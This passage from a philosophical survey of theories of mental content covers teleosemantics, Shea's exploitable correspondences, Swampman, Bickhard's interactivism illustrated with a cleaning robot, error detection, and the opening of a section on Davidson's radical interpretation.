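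Millikan works out what a bee's dance means by asking what condition explains why the watchers' response to dances of that kind helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. That condition was the presence of nectar at the place they flew to. The strength of gravity also mattered, but Millikan wants the least detailed explanation of this particular response, which can leave gravity out. She calls it a *Normal* explanation, with a capital N, because the conditions it cites may be rare. Few sperm fertilise an egg, for example, but fertilising eggs explains why sperm exist. A dance can therefore be wrong, and most dances in a bad summer could be wrong without any change in what they mean.

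In the frog, the consumer is whatever moves the tongue and swallows the catch. Its response helped the frog's ancestors when there was food at the spot, so the firing means roughly that there is food there, and firing at a pellet is an error. Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle whether the firing means food, a fly or a small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things within reach were flies, and the flies were food. Whichever of the three we say the frogs were catching, they ate the same things and left the same number of offspring.

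Millikan can reply that her theory appeals to an explanation, which can separate properties that a mere record of what frogs ate cannot. Being dark did not make flies nourishing. But the explanation of why the cells fired does include the fact that the flies were small, dark and moving. Papic distinguishes output-oriented teleosemantics, such as Millikan's, from input-oriented versions, which focus on the mechanism that produces the representation. Karen Neander, who defended an input-oriented version, thought that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. The choice seems to depend partly on what one wants content to explain. Saying that a frog took pellets for food helps explain why it starves in a tank full of them, but saying that it registers only size, darkness and movement is more helpful for explaining why it can't tell pellets from flies.

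Paul Pietroski invented a case to show that looking only at success can mislead. Creatures called kimus like the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys, so natural selection has favoured the kimus' taste for red. Pietroski thought it obvious that the kimus represent redness and have no thoughts about snorfs, which living kimus have never met. Shea accepts that the states of sufficiently simple kimus would instead represent the direction free of snorfs. He thinks readers who find this absurd are probably imagining that the kimus consciously see red.

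### Correlations and maps that a system exploits

Shea thinks that teleosemantics works less well for brains than for bees. Signals in the brain run forwards, backwards and sideways between regions, and it is often hard to find a separate consumer that takes in a sign and produces behaviour. Evolved functions may also be too general. A person who learns to recognise a loon's call uses a mechanism that evolved to find patterns in sound, and its function does not determine whether the resulting state is about loons, one loon or a pattern of sound waves.

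His own theory starts from the tasks a system performs. Roughly, something is a system's task if the system can achieve it in varied circumstances and does so because of natural selection, learning from feedback, deliberate design, or the contribution that achieving it makes to the organism's survival. The system has internal states that correlate with things in the world or correspond to them structurally. A state's content comes from the correlation or correspondence that most directly explains how the system performs its task. Shea applies this theory to the states that cognitive scientists study in brains, and leaves aside beliefs, desires and conscious experiences, which he thinks may need a different theory.

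The relevant task for the frog is catching flies. The firing also correlates with a pattern on the retina, but that correlation helps to explain the catch only because the pattern correlates with a fly, so the firing more plausibly represents the fly. Shea also prefers *fly* to *thing worth eating*, because frogs have other mechanisms for catching other prey, and giving them all the same content would hide their differences. He does not require the frog to be able to distinguish flies from pellets. But he cannot decide between *fly*, as a biologist would classify it, and *flying nutritious object*, so he settles for "flyish", because he thinks such a simple system has no more definite content. This is reasonable, although it means the frog example may not help to decide between the theories.

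Shea's main example of structural correspondence is the rat hippocampus, a brain region that rats use to find their way. Each of its *place cells* fires when the rat is in one particular place, such as the top right corner of a box. This alone is only correlation, but cells for nearby places also tend to activate one another, even though the cells are not laid out in the brain like a map. When the rat is at rest, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes it is about to take to food.

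Shea simplifies by supposing that the rat goes through several of these sequences and follows the one that finishes first, though the search probably spreads across all the cells at once. The sequences give the rat a short route because the pattern of activation among the cells matches which places are near each other. One cell's activation of another represents that their two places are close together.

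As Newman's objection showed, a correspondence by itself is worth very little. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a great achievement, because it produced sheets on which people could readily see distances, and those distances matched ones on the ground that mattered to the colonial government. Shea turns this into two conditions that make a correspondence exploitable:

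- What happens in the system depends systematically on the relation among the vehicles.
- The corresponding things and relation in the world matter to the system's tasks.

The correspondence must also help to explain how the system performs a task. The place cells meet all these conditions, but the alarm calls of vervet monkeys do not. Vervets have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards than snakes, so one can define a relation among the calls that mirrors *higher than*. But vervets do not compare one call with another, so this relation represents nothing. Bees do not compare dances either, and Shea concludes that the dances represent by correlation alone.

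Like Lewis's natural properties, these conditions help rule out arbitrary interpretations, but they are relative to the system. A shuffled assignment of place cells to places would preserve some pattern, but it would not explain how the rat reaches its food. The cells might still represent either absolute positions or positions relative to landmarks, and Shea accepts that the content may be indeterminate between them.

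In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) uses a cricket that listens for bats to show that how much the word "exploit" rules out depends on its definition. Suppose that a cell in the cricket's ear fires 50 times as fast when there is ultrasound, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. The relation *50 times as fast* between the cell's states then corresponds to the relation *20,000 times the frequency* between the sounds, and the cricket escapes because the states and sounds match up. This simple detector counts as a structural representation on a broad definition, but not on one that requires the cricket to use the relation between the two states, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map. Artiga doubts that the stricter definitions support the view that using structure is what makes something a clear case of representation,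 since the added conditions may explain this instead. This is less of a problem for Shea, because on his theory a detector can still represent by correlation.

On all four accounts, a state is about something in the environment. Dupre argues in *Correspondence and Construction* that colour vision and speech perception may have no suitable object there. Scientists widely regard both as representational, but the colours and speech sounds that people perceive do not seem to match any property outside the perceiver. If people get on perfectly well with such representations, accuracy does not always explain success, though it does when a rat finds its food. Dupre accepts the standard explanation for depth perception and navigation, so the objection limits the scope of these theories but does not refute them where they work best.

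### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman would walk, talk and greet the original's friends as the original does. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on evolutionary history, none of Swampman's states is about anything, although anyone who met him would think he was talking about something.

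The theories differ more clearly over a swamp frog, a copy of an ordinary frog that forms by chance and has no evolutionary history. It snaps at the first pellet that passes. On Millikan's theory, the firing of its cells means nothing, so the snap is not a mistake. On Dretske's theory of learned functions, the firing has no content until the frog learns something. On Fodor's theory, content depends on which causal connections depend on which others. These dependencies are the same in both frogs, so the swamp frog's cells are about small dark moving things from the start.

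Millikan replies that scientists can generalise about people because people share a history, and Swampman does not belong to that group. Shea finds this unsatisfying because predictions based on ordinary people would also be correct for him, which suggests that Swampman and ordinary people share some present property that would explain why the predictions succeed.

Shea's own defence of history is that scientists attribute content to explain why a creature's behaviour succeeds or fails. When Swampman first appears, nothing yet makes one outcome a success and another a failure. But as he eats, avoids cars and learns from the results, some of his behaviour persists because of what it achieves, and his states soon begin to have content. Landau and Keren welcome this weaker requirement because it could apply to artificial systems, which have no evolutionary past.

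Shea gives little weight to the intuition that Swampman has thoughts from the first second, but he takes the case seriously because anyone who bases aboutness on history must explain why the past matters. His answer is better than Millikan's, since it requires no more history than success and failure do. It is easiest to accept for simple states. For example, a fuel gauge that lightning assembled in a swamp would not be about any tank until someone connected it to one. Swampman's apparent thoughts about his friends are harder to dismiss, but Shea's theory does not cover states of that kind.

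### The reader inside the reader

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defends an informal version of teleosemantics in which a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. He came to it through a puzzle about the popular comparison of beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. A paper map is about a town because people draw it and read it, and they can do this only because they have beliefs about the town. If those beliefs are maps too, they need an inner reader, which philosophers call a *homunculus* (little man), and that reader needs further beliefs, and so on without end.

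Demski argues that correspondence cannot explain why a map is about a town and the town is not about the map, even if the map corresponds to the town whether or not anyone reads it. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is the same in both directions. He also doubts that beliefs are about whatever they fit best, because someone blindfolded in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of their surroundings. Optimisation supplies a direction, because mapmakers change the map to fit the town and leave the town alone. An architect's plan works the other way round, since builders change the site to fit the plan.

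The regress may return if the optimisers have minds. To find out what "thermodynamics" was optimised to reflect, one would have to look at what the physicists who refined the concept were trying to describe, and their concepts would then need explaining in the same way. Demski's account can avoid this only if some optimisation happens without a mind, as it does in natural selection and may do in learning from reward. Shea makes the same point about consumers. A honeybee can respond to a dance by flying off in a certain direction without understanding the dance, and this response is part of what gives the dance its meaning. The aboutness of a paper map may depend on several minds, but the explanation can end in processes that no one has to interpret.

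This stops the regress, but "optimised to reflect" hides the difficulty raised by the frog example. Natural selection favoured frogs that ate, and if missing a fly harms a frog more than a wasted snap does, it will favour cells that fire too readily. Whether such cells were optimised to reflect food or small dark moving things is the same dispute as before. Lies are also a problem, because a liar chooses a sentence to produce a false belief, not to be accurate, so on the simple definition the sentence would lack its ordinary meaning. Demski recognises this problem and distinguishes what a speaker intends from what a word is supposed to mean in a community that maintains its proper use.

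### Whether the theories presuppose a system that represents

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that the regress has a subtler form. Theories of content may explain what a representation is about, but Wu asks how a physical system comes to have representations. Wu examines five approaches, including teleosemantics, and concludes that each relies at some point on a concept that applies only to systems that already represent.

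Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, but objects to the other half of the theory, which says that a state has content only if the system uses it in the right way. Wu describes such a system as one that uses its states "as guiding representations". If so, the theory starts from a system that already uses representations, and explaining how that system arose would require an earlier one of the same kind. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication, and makes a similar charge against Dretske's learning period and the internal organisation that Shea requires.

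Wu acknowledges that the charge is open to counterexample, and a simple animal seems to provide one. In a distant ancestor of the frog, a mutation might connect a light-sensitive cell to a muscle. When something small and dark drifted past, the cell would fire and the muscle would twitch, sometimes bringing food to the animal's mouth. Its offspring would inherit the connection, eat better than their rivals and multiply. The only "use" in this story is that a muscle contracts when a cell fires. Nothing in the story presupposes that the firing represents anything, but after enough generations the firing meets Millikan's conditions for being about food. There may be no first generation in which it meets them, but the same is true of most things that evolve.

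Wu would answer that this is only a physical history and does not explain why the firing counts as a representation. But according to teleosemantics, representing consists in having such a history and use, at least in simple cases. One can doubt this, as one can doubt any claim about what something consists in, but doubting that the theory is true gives no reason to think it circular.

Wu's argument has more force against its stated target, a richer kind of representation. States of this kind are directed at something, the system's operations on them are sensitive to what they are about, and the system is organised so that it detects when they are wrong. The sensitivity requirement is ambiguous. In Shea's theory, the physical properties of vehicles drive every step, and no part of a brain responds to content as such. If Wu's requirement rules out such systems, probably no physical system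 could satisfy it. If the steps need only make sense in light of the content, the rat's choice of route satisfies the requirement.

The requirement that the system recognise its own errors is harder to meet. By Millikan's standard, a frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented it, but this counts as an error because of the history of the frog's ancestors. Nothing in the frog has to register the error, and it may snap at the next pellet just as readily. Mark Bickhard raises this objection to all such theories, because a system cannot consult the facts that supposedly give its states their content.

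## Representation as anticipated interaction

Bickhard thinks the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan share a mistake that goes back to the ancient Greeks. They treat representation as fundamentally a kind of code, an assumption he calls *encodingism*. In his theory, *interactivism*, representation begins with what a system is ready to do next. A system that is ready for an interaction treats its surroundings as ones in which that interaction will work. If they are not, the interaction fails in a way the system can detect. If Bickhard is right, a system can check at least some of its representations without independent access to what they represent.

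### What codes borrow

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. The dots are useful because a telegraph wire can carry them but not letters. However, as Bickhard points out in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, they have only the content they borrow from the letter. One code can stand for another, as when a computer stores the dots as ones and zeros, but the borrowing has to stop somewhere. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard asks what a symbol X in the bottom layer could mean. By assumption, X does not borrow from any other representation. If X is still a code, it can borrow only from itself, so X stands for whatever X stands for, which gives it no content. The bottom layer must therefore be something other than a code.

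Many philosophers would say that the bottom layer consists of natural correspondences, which need no convention. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, replies with the example of a detector in a mine that counts neutrinos from the sun. The laws of physics make the count vary with fusion in the sun, but he argues that it encodes the fusion only for physicists who already know about both and how they are connected. Similarly, a scientist who can observe both a frog's retina and the light falling on it can treat the retina's activity as a code for the light, but the frog cannot.

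There are also too many correspondences. When someone sees a table, the activity in their brain corresponds to the table, but also to the light in front of their eyes, the table as it was yesterday, the making of the table and the ancient supernova that produced its materials. Bickhard argues that someone could pick one of these as what the activity represents only if they could already represent the candidates.

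Fodor once argued that learning can only combine and test concepts that people already have, so the basic concepts must be innate. Bickhard replies that if new content can come only from old content, evolution could not have produced the first representation either. No representations existed at the Big Bang and some exist now, so content must be able to arise from things that have no content.

These arguments defeat the view that all content is borrowed, but Millikan and Shea do not hold that view; they ground content in function and use. The neutrino count is a poor model for the frog's retina because only the physicists use the count, whereas the frog's tongue moves when its retinal cells fire. Bickhard therefore needs another reason why function and use of this kind are not enough to ground content.

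### Errors that a system can detect

His reason is *system-detectable error*, the requirement that a system can sometimes, if fallibly, discover that its own representations are wrong. A stuck fuel gauge misrepresents the level in the tank but cannot detect the error. An animal that could never detect its own errors could not correct its behaviour or learn from its mistakes. Animals do both, so Bickhard concludes that any theory that rules out such detection must be false.

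Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that the usual theories have this consequence. To detect an error, a system would have to compare what its state is supposed to represent with what the state is responding to now. If causes or correlations give the state its content, the system would need to know what the state is caused by or correlated with. On Fodor's theory, it would need to know whether the horses' power to cause the thought depends on the cows'. On Millikan's, a frog would have to compare the history of its ancestors with the pebble in front of it. Even if it knew this history, it would still have to identify the pebble, which is what the representation was supposed to do. Gładziejewski explains in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* that trying to make this comparison leads to a regress, because checking one representation would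 take a second, and checking the second would take a third.

Bickhard uses the comparison argument against theories of content. He thinks the sceptics' reasoning is valid but applies only to codes. He concludes that people's basic representations are not codes, rather than that people know nothing about the world.

He also has a more specific objection to Fodor. A poison can mimic a neurotransmitter, one of the molecules that carry signals between nerve cells, and dock on the same receptor. It can do this only because the receptor accepts the transmitter, while the transmitter would dock even if the poison could not. The dependence is asymmetric, as it is between horses and cows. But the cell has only malfunctioned, without mistaking the poison for anything. Fodor meant his condition to be sufficient for content, so a case that meets the condition but involves no content counts against him.

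The argument from learning is less secure. In Shea's example of the light and the peanuts, the animal stays hungry if the peanuts stop, and eventually gives up reaching for them. It has learned from its errors without comparing the content of its state with anything. Dretske can say that the state was false and that the missing reward made the animal change. Bickhard would reply that the missing reward alone then explains the change, because the correlation between the light and the peanut has no effect inside the animal. He therefore tries to build content from the difference between what the animal was ready for and what it got, which the animal can register.

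### How an anticipation fails

In Bickhard's schematic example, part of a machine interacts with its surroundings and ends up in one of two internal states, A or B. If the machine has a certain goal, it carries out strategy S27 after reaching A and S433 after reaching B.

Suppose the machine is a cleaning robot with a low battery. It nudges whatever is in front of it. If the object gives slightly, as its spring-loaded charging dock does, a sensor ends in state A. If the object is rigid, the sensor ends in state B. Strategy S27 is to press forward and hold still, while S433 is to back away and try elsewhere. The robot also has an internal state C, which it enters when current reaches its battery. The process then goes as follows:

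1. The robot nudges something and its sensor ends in A.
2. State A activates a pointer to S27. A pointer is just the address of another part of the program, and it marks S27 as available.
3. A second pointer links S27 to C, the outcome that S27 should lead to.
4. The robot selects S27 and presses forward.
5. It enters C or it does not, and either result can change what it does next.

If the object was a sofa cushion, the robot presses forward and never enters C, so it registers that its anticipation was false. It can do this without representing the cushion, the dock or even C, because pointing to one of its own states requires only an address. Bickhard needs the anticipated outcome to be internal. If it were external, such as *being at the dock*, the robot would have to represent it, and he would be explaining representation by representation. The anticipated and actual outcomes are both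 inside the robot, so it can compare them without access to anything outside.

The surroundings still determine which outcome occurs. S27 leads to C only if there is a dock with power and clean contacts. The robot has no list of these conditions, but pressing forward *presupposes* them, in Bickhard's term, and the presupposition may be false. The content is implicit in the robot's readiness to press forward, and amounts to something like "this is a place where S27 leads to C".

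State A has no content of its own. It sorts surroundings into those that produce A and those that don't, without describing either. Bickhard calls this *contact* with the environment, and he thinks other theories mistakenly treat it as content. If A were a representation, one would have to ask whether it meant *dock* or *dock or cushion* (the disjunction problem), but on his account the question does not arise. Likewise, the firing of a frog's cells puts the frog in contact with a fly, but what the frog represents is the opportunity to flick its tongue and eat.

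Simple creatures might go straight from contact to action, but a frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk has to choose between eating and jumping into the water. It needs some way to mark both actions as available before it does either. Which interactions are available depends on the agent's surroundings. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, gives the example that nobody can get a beer out of the fridge in the middle of a forest. An agent that often tried interactions its surroundings didn't support would do poorly.

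Bickhard's account of why failing to enter C is an *error*, and not simply something else that happens, starts with a candle flame. The flame keeps itself going by melting and vaporising wax and drawing in fresh oxygen. Unlike a rock, it stops existing if something cuts it off from its surroundings. A flame can do only one thing, but a bacterium can swim while it is heading towards more sugar and tumble when it is heading towards less. For Bickhard, an activity serves a function if it helps a system of this kind to persist. This requires no history, so the heart of a lion that appeared by chance would serve a function from its first beat. On Millikan's theory it would not, and Bickhard objects that her theory makes functions irrelevant to how an animal works now.

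By this standard the robot is a doubtful case, because a flat battery does not destroy it. Its failures may be errors only for the owner who wants clean floors. Anticipation works the same way whether or not a system's persistence depends on it, but that dependence gives a reason why failure matters to the system itself.

### Blocks and numbers

The robot's readiness to press forward falls far short of a thought about a dock. To explain how an agent can represent objects as well as opportunities, Bickhard relies on the fact that one interaction can make others available. Opening the fridge door, for example, makes it possible to get a drink. An agent's conditional expectations therefore form a web, which the agent updates as it acts and as its surroundings change.

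A child's toy block corresponds to a small part of such a web. The child can look at the block, turn it, chew it, drop it or throw it. Each of these leads to the others, perhaps through further steps, so a child who sees the front of the block can turn it over to see the back. These possibilities stay within reach through many changes, such as when the child leaves the room or puts the block in the toy box, but they disappear if someone crushes or burns the block. For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have such a stable, interconnected cluster of anticipations. He takes the idea from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget.

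This explains how a child can see a whole block at a glance when only one side is in view. The child anticipates what turning it would reveal, and if the "block" is only a picture, an attempt to turn it will fail. Bickhard gives a similar account of seeing a straight line. The line's image stimulates an irregular set of receptors in the eye, but that pattern stays the same as the eye moves along the line. If the line is slightly curved, the pattern changes. Seeing the line as straight is anticipating that the pattern would stay the same if the eye moved, whether or not it does.

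Numbers are harder to account for because nobody can physically interact with the number three. Bickhard imagines a system that tries something three times before giving up, as the robot might press against a dock three times before moving on. Threeness is then a property of how the system behaves, and not necessarily of anything in its surroundings. The system cannot interact with this property directly, but a second system could detect and represent it by interacting with the first as the first interacts with the world. A third system could represent properties of the second, and so on.

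Bickhard offers these sketches to show that the account does not obviously fail for objects and numbers. The block is the more convincing example, because a child's expectations about it really are connected in this way. The account of three explains how a system could recognise an instance of three steps, but much more would be needed to explain the thought that there is no largest prime number.

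### Holding a distant referent steady

Suppose a fault puts the robot in state C when no current is reaching its battery. It presses against a cushion, enters C and waits. This is what it anticipated, so by the internal standard it has made no error, but it is not charging. The anticipation seems to have been about the robot's own next state, not a dock or even electricity.

Bickhard can say that the activity failed because it did nothing to keep the system going. But then he has two standards of error. One is whether an anticipated state occurs, which the system can detect. The other is whether its activity contributes to its survival, which it usually cannot detect at the time. If content depends on the first standard, errors are detectable, but the content concerns little beyond the system's own states. If it depends on the second, the content can concern more of the world, but some errors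 go undetected, as they do on Millikan's theory. Bickhard also accepts that an interactive representation does not specify a unique object. He regards this as a strength, since an animal needs to distinguish only what matters to its next actions.

The robot's later anticipations offer some help. After an hour in C, it should be able to clean several rooms. If it slows down in the first, this anticipation has failed, and a better robot could use the failure to recalibrate its charge sensor. Such corrections connect a state to something more distant than the signal that immediately produces it.

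The idea of *reference maintenance* develops this point. Suppose a laptop shows its battery at 84 per cent. The reading indicates several things at once:

- The program that draws the text received the number 84.
- A chip in the battery calculated 84 from recent measurements of current, the times of those measurements and a reference point from when the battery was last full.
- The battery holds about 84 per cent of its full charge.

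The nearer meanings are more robust because little can disrupt the link between the program and the text on the screen. Many things can disrupt the link between the charge and the screen, including noise, a drifting sensor or someone feeding the chip false data, so engineers add mechanisms to compensate. For example, if the current sensor reads slightly high, the chip's running total drifts away from the true charge, and the chip resets the total to 100 when the battery is next full. This changes how the number relates to the sensor's measurements in order to preserve how it relates to the charge.

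That is a reason to say the number is about the charge, not the measurements. It also defines what counts as a fault. If the screen shows 84 when the battery is nearly empty, the reading is wrong even if every program passed the number on correctly, because the corrections serve to keep the number in line with the charge. This doesn't require a designer's intention, since organisms also have mechanisms that compensate for drift and noise. An animal can act only through its own muscles and senses, so to deal with distant things unaided, it has to make these corrections.

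This is not circular, because an engineer can recognise a correction without already knowing the referent, by disturbing the sensor, the chip or the temperature and seeing which relation the system restores. Bickhard's requirement is also relevant here, because the chip registers a mismatch when the battery is full and the running total is not at 100.

But reference maintenance does not always single out one referent. The chip has to detect a full battery by some sign, perhaps its voltage. If that sign changes as the battery ages, the resets will keep the number in line with the voltage while it drifts away from the charge. One could then say that the chip maintains its reference to charge badly or its reference to voltage well. For a laptop, the designers' purpose and the owner's interest in when the machine will shut down are reasons to choose the charge. For an organism without a designer,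 one would have to appeal to function or to what the organism needs, and the dispute over flies, food and small dark things returns. Error correction rules out many nearby candidates, but it cannot settle whether the system represents the most distant sign it uses to correct itself or something beyond that sign.

### Failure without misrepresentation, and success without accuracy

Suppose the robot presses against its real dock and gets no current. The dock may have no power, its contacts may be dirty, or the robot may have stopped a centimetre short. Bickhard accepts that failure indicates only that at least one presupposition was false. Duhem raised the same problem about experiments, and here it affects what the robot can represent as well as what it can diagnose. If the robot can register only that something went wrong, it is hard to see how it could represent that the contacts are dirty.

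Not every failure involves misrepresentation. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, note that an agent can also fail because it chose unsuitable means or because something unforeseeable intervened, such as a meteor strike. They contrast this with the case of Alice, who waits for the 9:05 bus without knowing that the service stopped the day before. If we could not attribute a false belief to her, her waiting would look irrational. The agent fails in both kinds of case, so we cannot tell from the failure alone whether a false belief caused it.

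One reply is that a simple system does not need to diagnose its failures. Bickhard thinks learning works by variation and selection, as evolution does. A system tries out new ways of interacting and drops those that fail. The robot could vary its angle, its speed or how hard it presses until something works, without representing what had been wrong. On this view, the content of a simple anticipation is the whole set of conditions, and the anticipation is false if any of them fails. That is consistent, but it makes the content of simple states very coarse.

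More complex systems can narrow down the fault. Bielecka and Miłkowski distinguish ordinary feedback, which may adjust a system without being sensitive to content, from control that checks a model's consistency against several sources of feedback. If the robot's wheels turned as expected and its camera shows the dock where it should be, the fault is more likely to be in the contacts or the power supply. *I err therefore I think* (2019) introduces a similar theory, a coherence model of misrepresentation in which a system can detect its own errors. As with the dipstick and the gauge, comparing the sources is useful because they go wrong for different reasons. The comparison also gives the parts of an anticipation separate roles, so that one can be wrong while the others are right.

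The opposite case, in which an action succeeds although a representation is wrong, seems just as awkward. In the Titchener illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. People who misjudge the discs still pick them up successfully. *Affordances and Intentionality* discusses this case as an objection to a closely related theory, on which a state represents whatever it guides action towards. The paper replies that the participants performed two actions, each guided by a different representation. They first chose which disc to pick up, guided by a wrong representation, and then grasped it, guided by a correct one.

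The reply fits the evidence that judgement and the guidance of movement rely on different parts of the visual system. But theorists could abuse it by adding another representation whenever success and accuracy don't match, and then no experiment could count against the link between them. The Titchener case avoids this problem because choosing and grasping are separate actions with separate conditions of success.

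### Whether the anticipation represents anything

Gładziejewski grants that representations guide action but denies that guiding action is enough to make something a representation. Bickhard identifies the content of an anticipation with the conditions under which the action would succeed. Gładziejewski argues that if that is all content is, scientists could explain the behaviour by describing actions and the conditions for their success, and the word "represents" would add nothing to the explanation.

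Gładziejewski gives an example from Randall Beer, who used simulated evolution to produce an agent, controlled by a small neural network, that catches circles and avoids diamonds as they fall towards it. Beer found no part of the network that worked as a model of the surroundings or as a detector for either shape. But as an object falls, patterns of activity that could lead to catching compete with others that could lead to avoiding, and either action may fail. Gładziejewski thinks these patterns satisfy Bickhard's definition, and that the definition is therefore too broad.

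He thinks adding the ability to detect error does not help. He imagines two robots whose networks contain no representations. Both get a signal when an action fails. One uses it to adjust the current action, and the other uses it to change its network for next time. Each detects a practical failure, but we could call this a *representational* error only if we already knew that a representation had guided the action.

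Bickhard has a partial answer. In the fuller version of his theory, a system indicates both an interaction and a particular internal outcome. Competing tendencies to act are not enough for that, and neither is a failure signal after the action. The cleaning robot links S27 to C before it moves, and the same action would be an error or not depending on which outcome it had linked. The action's conditions of success do not determine this by themselves. On this version, some very simple creatures may no longer count as representing anything. If a bacterium just swims or tumbles in response to sugar, nothing in it seems to indicate an outcome, although Bickhard uses it to introduce the kind of system from which representation arises.

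Gładziejewski's own remedy is to add correspondence. He proposes that a representation must guide action by means of a match between its structure and the structure of what it represents. Suppose three people cross an unfamiliar city. One follows a local guide, one follows a trail of red balls and one uses a map. Something guides each of them, but only the third relies on a representation, because only her success depends on whether the map's structure matches the city's.

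Bickhard uses a toy car to show why a match in structure is not enough for representation. The car, described by the philosopher Robert Cummins, steers by a peg running along a groove in a card, and it gets through a maze if the groove has the same shape as the path. Bickhard points out that if the car responded to magnetisation along the groove instead of its shape, the same card would have a different structure for the car. And if the goal were to hit a certain wall, a card that took the car safely through the maze would be the wrong one. Which structure counts depends on how the system uses the card and what it is trying to do. This is an objection to correspondence as a complete theory, but not to Gładziejewski's proposal, which already includes use. With a map, an agent's anticipations can be about streets it has not reached, and their failure gives it a reason to correct the map.

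### Absent things, the past and undetectable error

People think about things that are not there to interact with. An account based on anticipated interaction can handle the cases closest to ordinary interaction. Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, gives the example of rats, which can find their way even in complete darkness. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away. The dog searches because of what it expects to find when it digs, and that expectation can fail. Bickhard's web of expectations also includes conditional ones whose conditions do not currently hold. A frog with no fly in sight would still be ready to flick its tongue if it detected one. Similarly, a child can have expectations about a block in a closed toy box.

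Beliefs about the past are harder to explain as anticipated interactions. Someone who believes that Rome had a certain emperor may expect to find the emperor's name on coins and in books, but the belief is about the emperor, and the coins are only evidence. Suppose one person believes that a particular dinosaur ate only ferns on its last afternoon, and another believes that it ate only cycads. If no trace of the meal has survived, they may anticipate the same interactions with rocks, museums and books, even though their beliefs differ and at most one is true.

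A defender could appeal to the conditional anticipations in the web. The two believers disagree about whether someone who had been there would have seen ferns or cycads. This separates the beliefs only if the believers can already think about *being there then*. Anticipations that begin from an agent's present situation do not obviously provide that ability.

Language might help to connect beliefs about dinosaurs with anticipated interactions. Bickhard treats an utterance as an interaction with the shared understanding of a situation, as when someone calls a meeting to order and changes what everyone there can do next. Claims about dinosaurs would then affect what speakers are ready to accept, deny or ask. Two people with different beliefs about a dinosaur's meal would answer a question about it differently, so their anticipated interactions would differ. But this is a difference in what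 they would say, and it leaves open how their words came to be about a dinosaur. Interactivism accounts for representations of what an agent can do next much better than for representations of what happened before anyone was around.

Some errors are also never discovered. If a friend gives Alice a lift before 9:05 and she never hears about the cancelled service, her belief about the bus is still false, although she could have found out by waiting. Bickhard's requirement allows for this, since a system need only be able to detect some of its errors.

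The frog is a harder test. Fodor, whom Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, contrasted it with Macbeth, who is startled by an imaginary dagger but can recover from the mistake. According to Fodor, frogs have no way to tell flies from pellets. On Bickhard's theory, whether the frog is wrong depends on which outcome it anticipates. If it anticipates only the feeling of something going down its throat, a pellet produces that feeling and the frog has made no error. If it anticipates a change in its gut that only food produces, that anticipation eventually fails, and the frog was wrong. Millikan would say it was wrong in either case, but Bickhard's verdict better explains whether the frog stops snapping at pellets.

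*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) takes a position close to Bickhard's on this point. Buckner bases content on how an agent would evaluate and revise its representations, whereas backward-looking theories base it on the agent's evolution or learning. The theory allows for misrepresentation, but only within limits set by the agent's own capacities for revision. Bielecka and Miłkowski make the weaker, more defensible claim that the ability to detect errors is evidence that a system has certain contents and helps determine what those contents are.

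David's reply to the comparison argument applies to the stronger view. The claim that a state can be wrong only if its owner could discover the error needs further argument, just as the claim that a belief can be true only if someone could verify it does. Bickhard argues that content must make a difference to the system that has it, because otherwise it exists only for an observer. That is plausible for states that a system uses to correct itself. But a frog's state could still have content that a biologist needs to explain why the frog goes hungry, even if the frog can never find out that the state was wrong.

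## Interpretivism: aboutness as what the best interpretation assigns

A biologist who explains that a frog went hungry because it mistook pellets for food is interpreting the frog. She assigns its states the contents that make the best sense of its behaviour. For *interpretivists*, a frog, a person or a machine believes something if the best interpretation of what it does in its surroundings includes that belief, and there is no further fact about content beyond that interpretation.

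If that is right, the demand for a separate check on aboutness is confused, because a state has no real content apart from its best interpretation for that interpretation to match. Interpretivists can still say that some interpretations are wrong. A passenger who thinks the fuel gauge shows the engine's temperature can't explain why the driver stops for petrol whenever the needle is low, while someone who thinks it shows the fuel level can. But an interpretation that was best by every relevant standard, given everything the system does and would do, could not be mistaken. On this view, whatever would justify a fully informed interpreter also gives the state its content, so the constitutive and checking questions are no longer independent. Whether the state is accurate still has to be checked separately, for example by using a dipstick to find out whether the tank is half full.

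Much depends on what makes an interpretation the best one. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretivists, give different accounts of this.

### Interpreting a language from scratch

Davidson approached the question through *radical interpretation*, a thought experiment he adapted from W. V. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a linguist among people whose language she does not know at all. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai!" She reasons as follows:

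1. She observes that the speaker held "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when he could see a rabbit.
2. After many such observations, she concludes that speakers hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
3. She takes this as evidence that "Gavagai!" *is* true, when someone says it, if and only if that person can see a rabbit.

The last step needs a further assumption, because whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what he believes. If he says "Gavagai!" when a cat runs past, the sentence may mean that there is a small animal, or that there is a rabbit and he has mistaken the cat for one. The linguist could work out either his meaning or his beliefs if she knew the other, but she knows neither.

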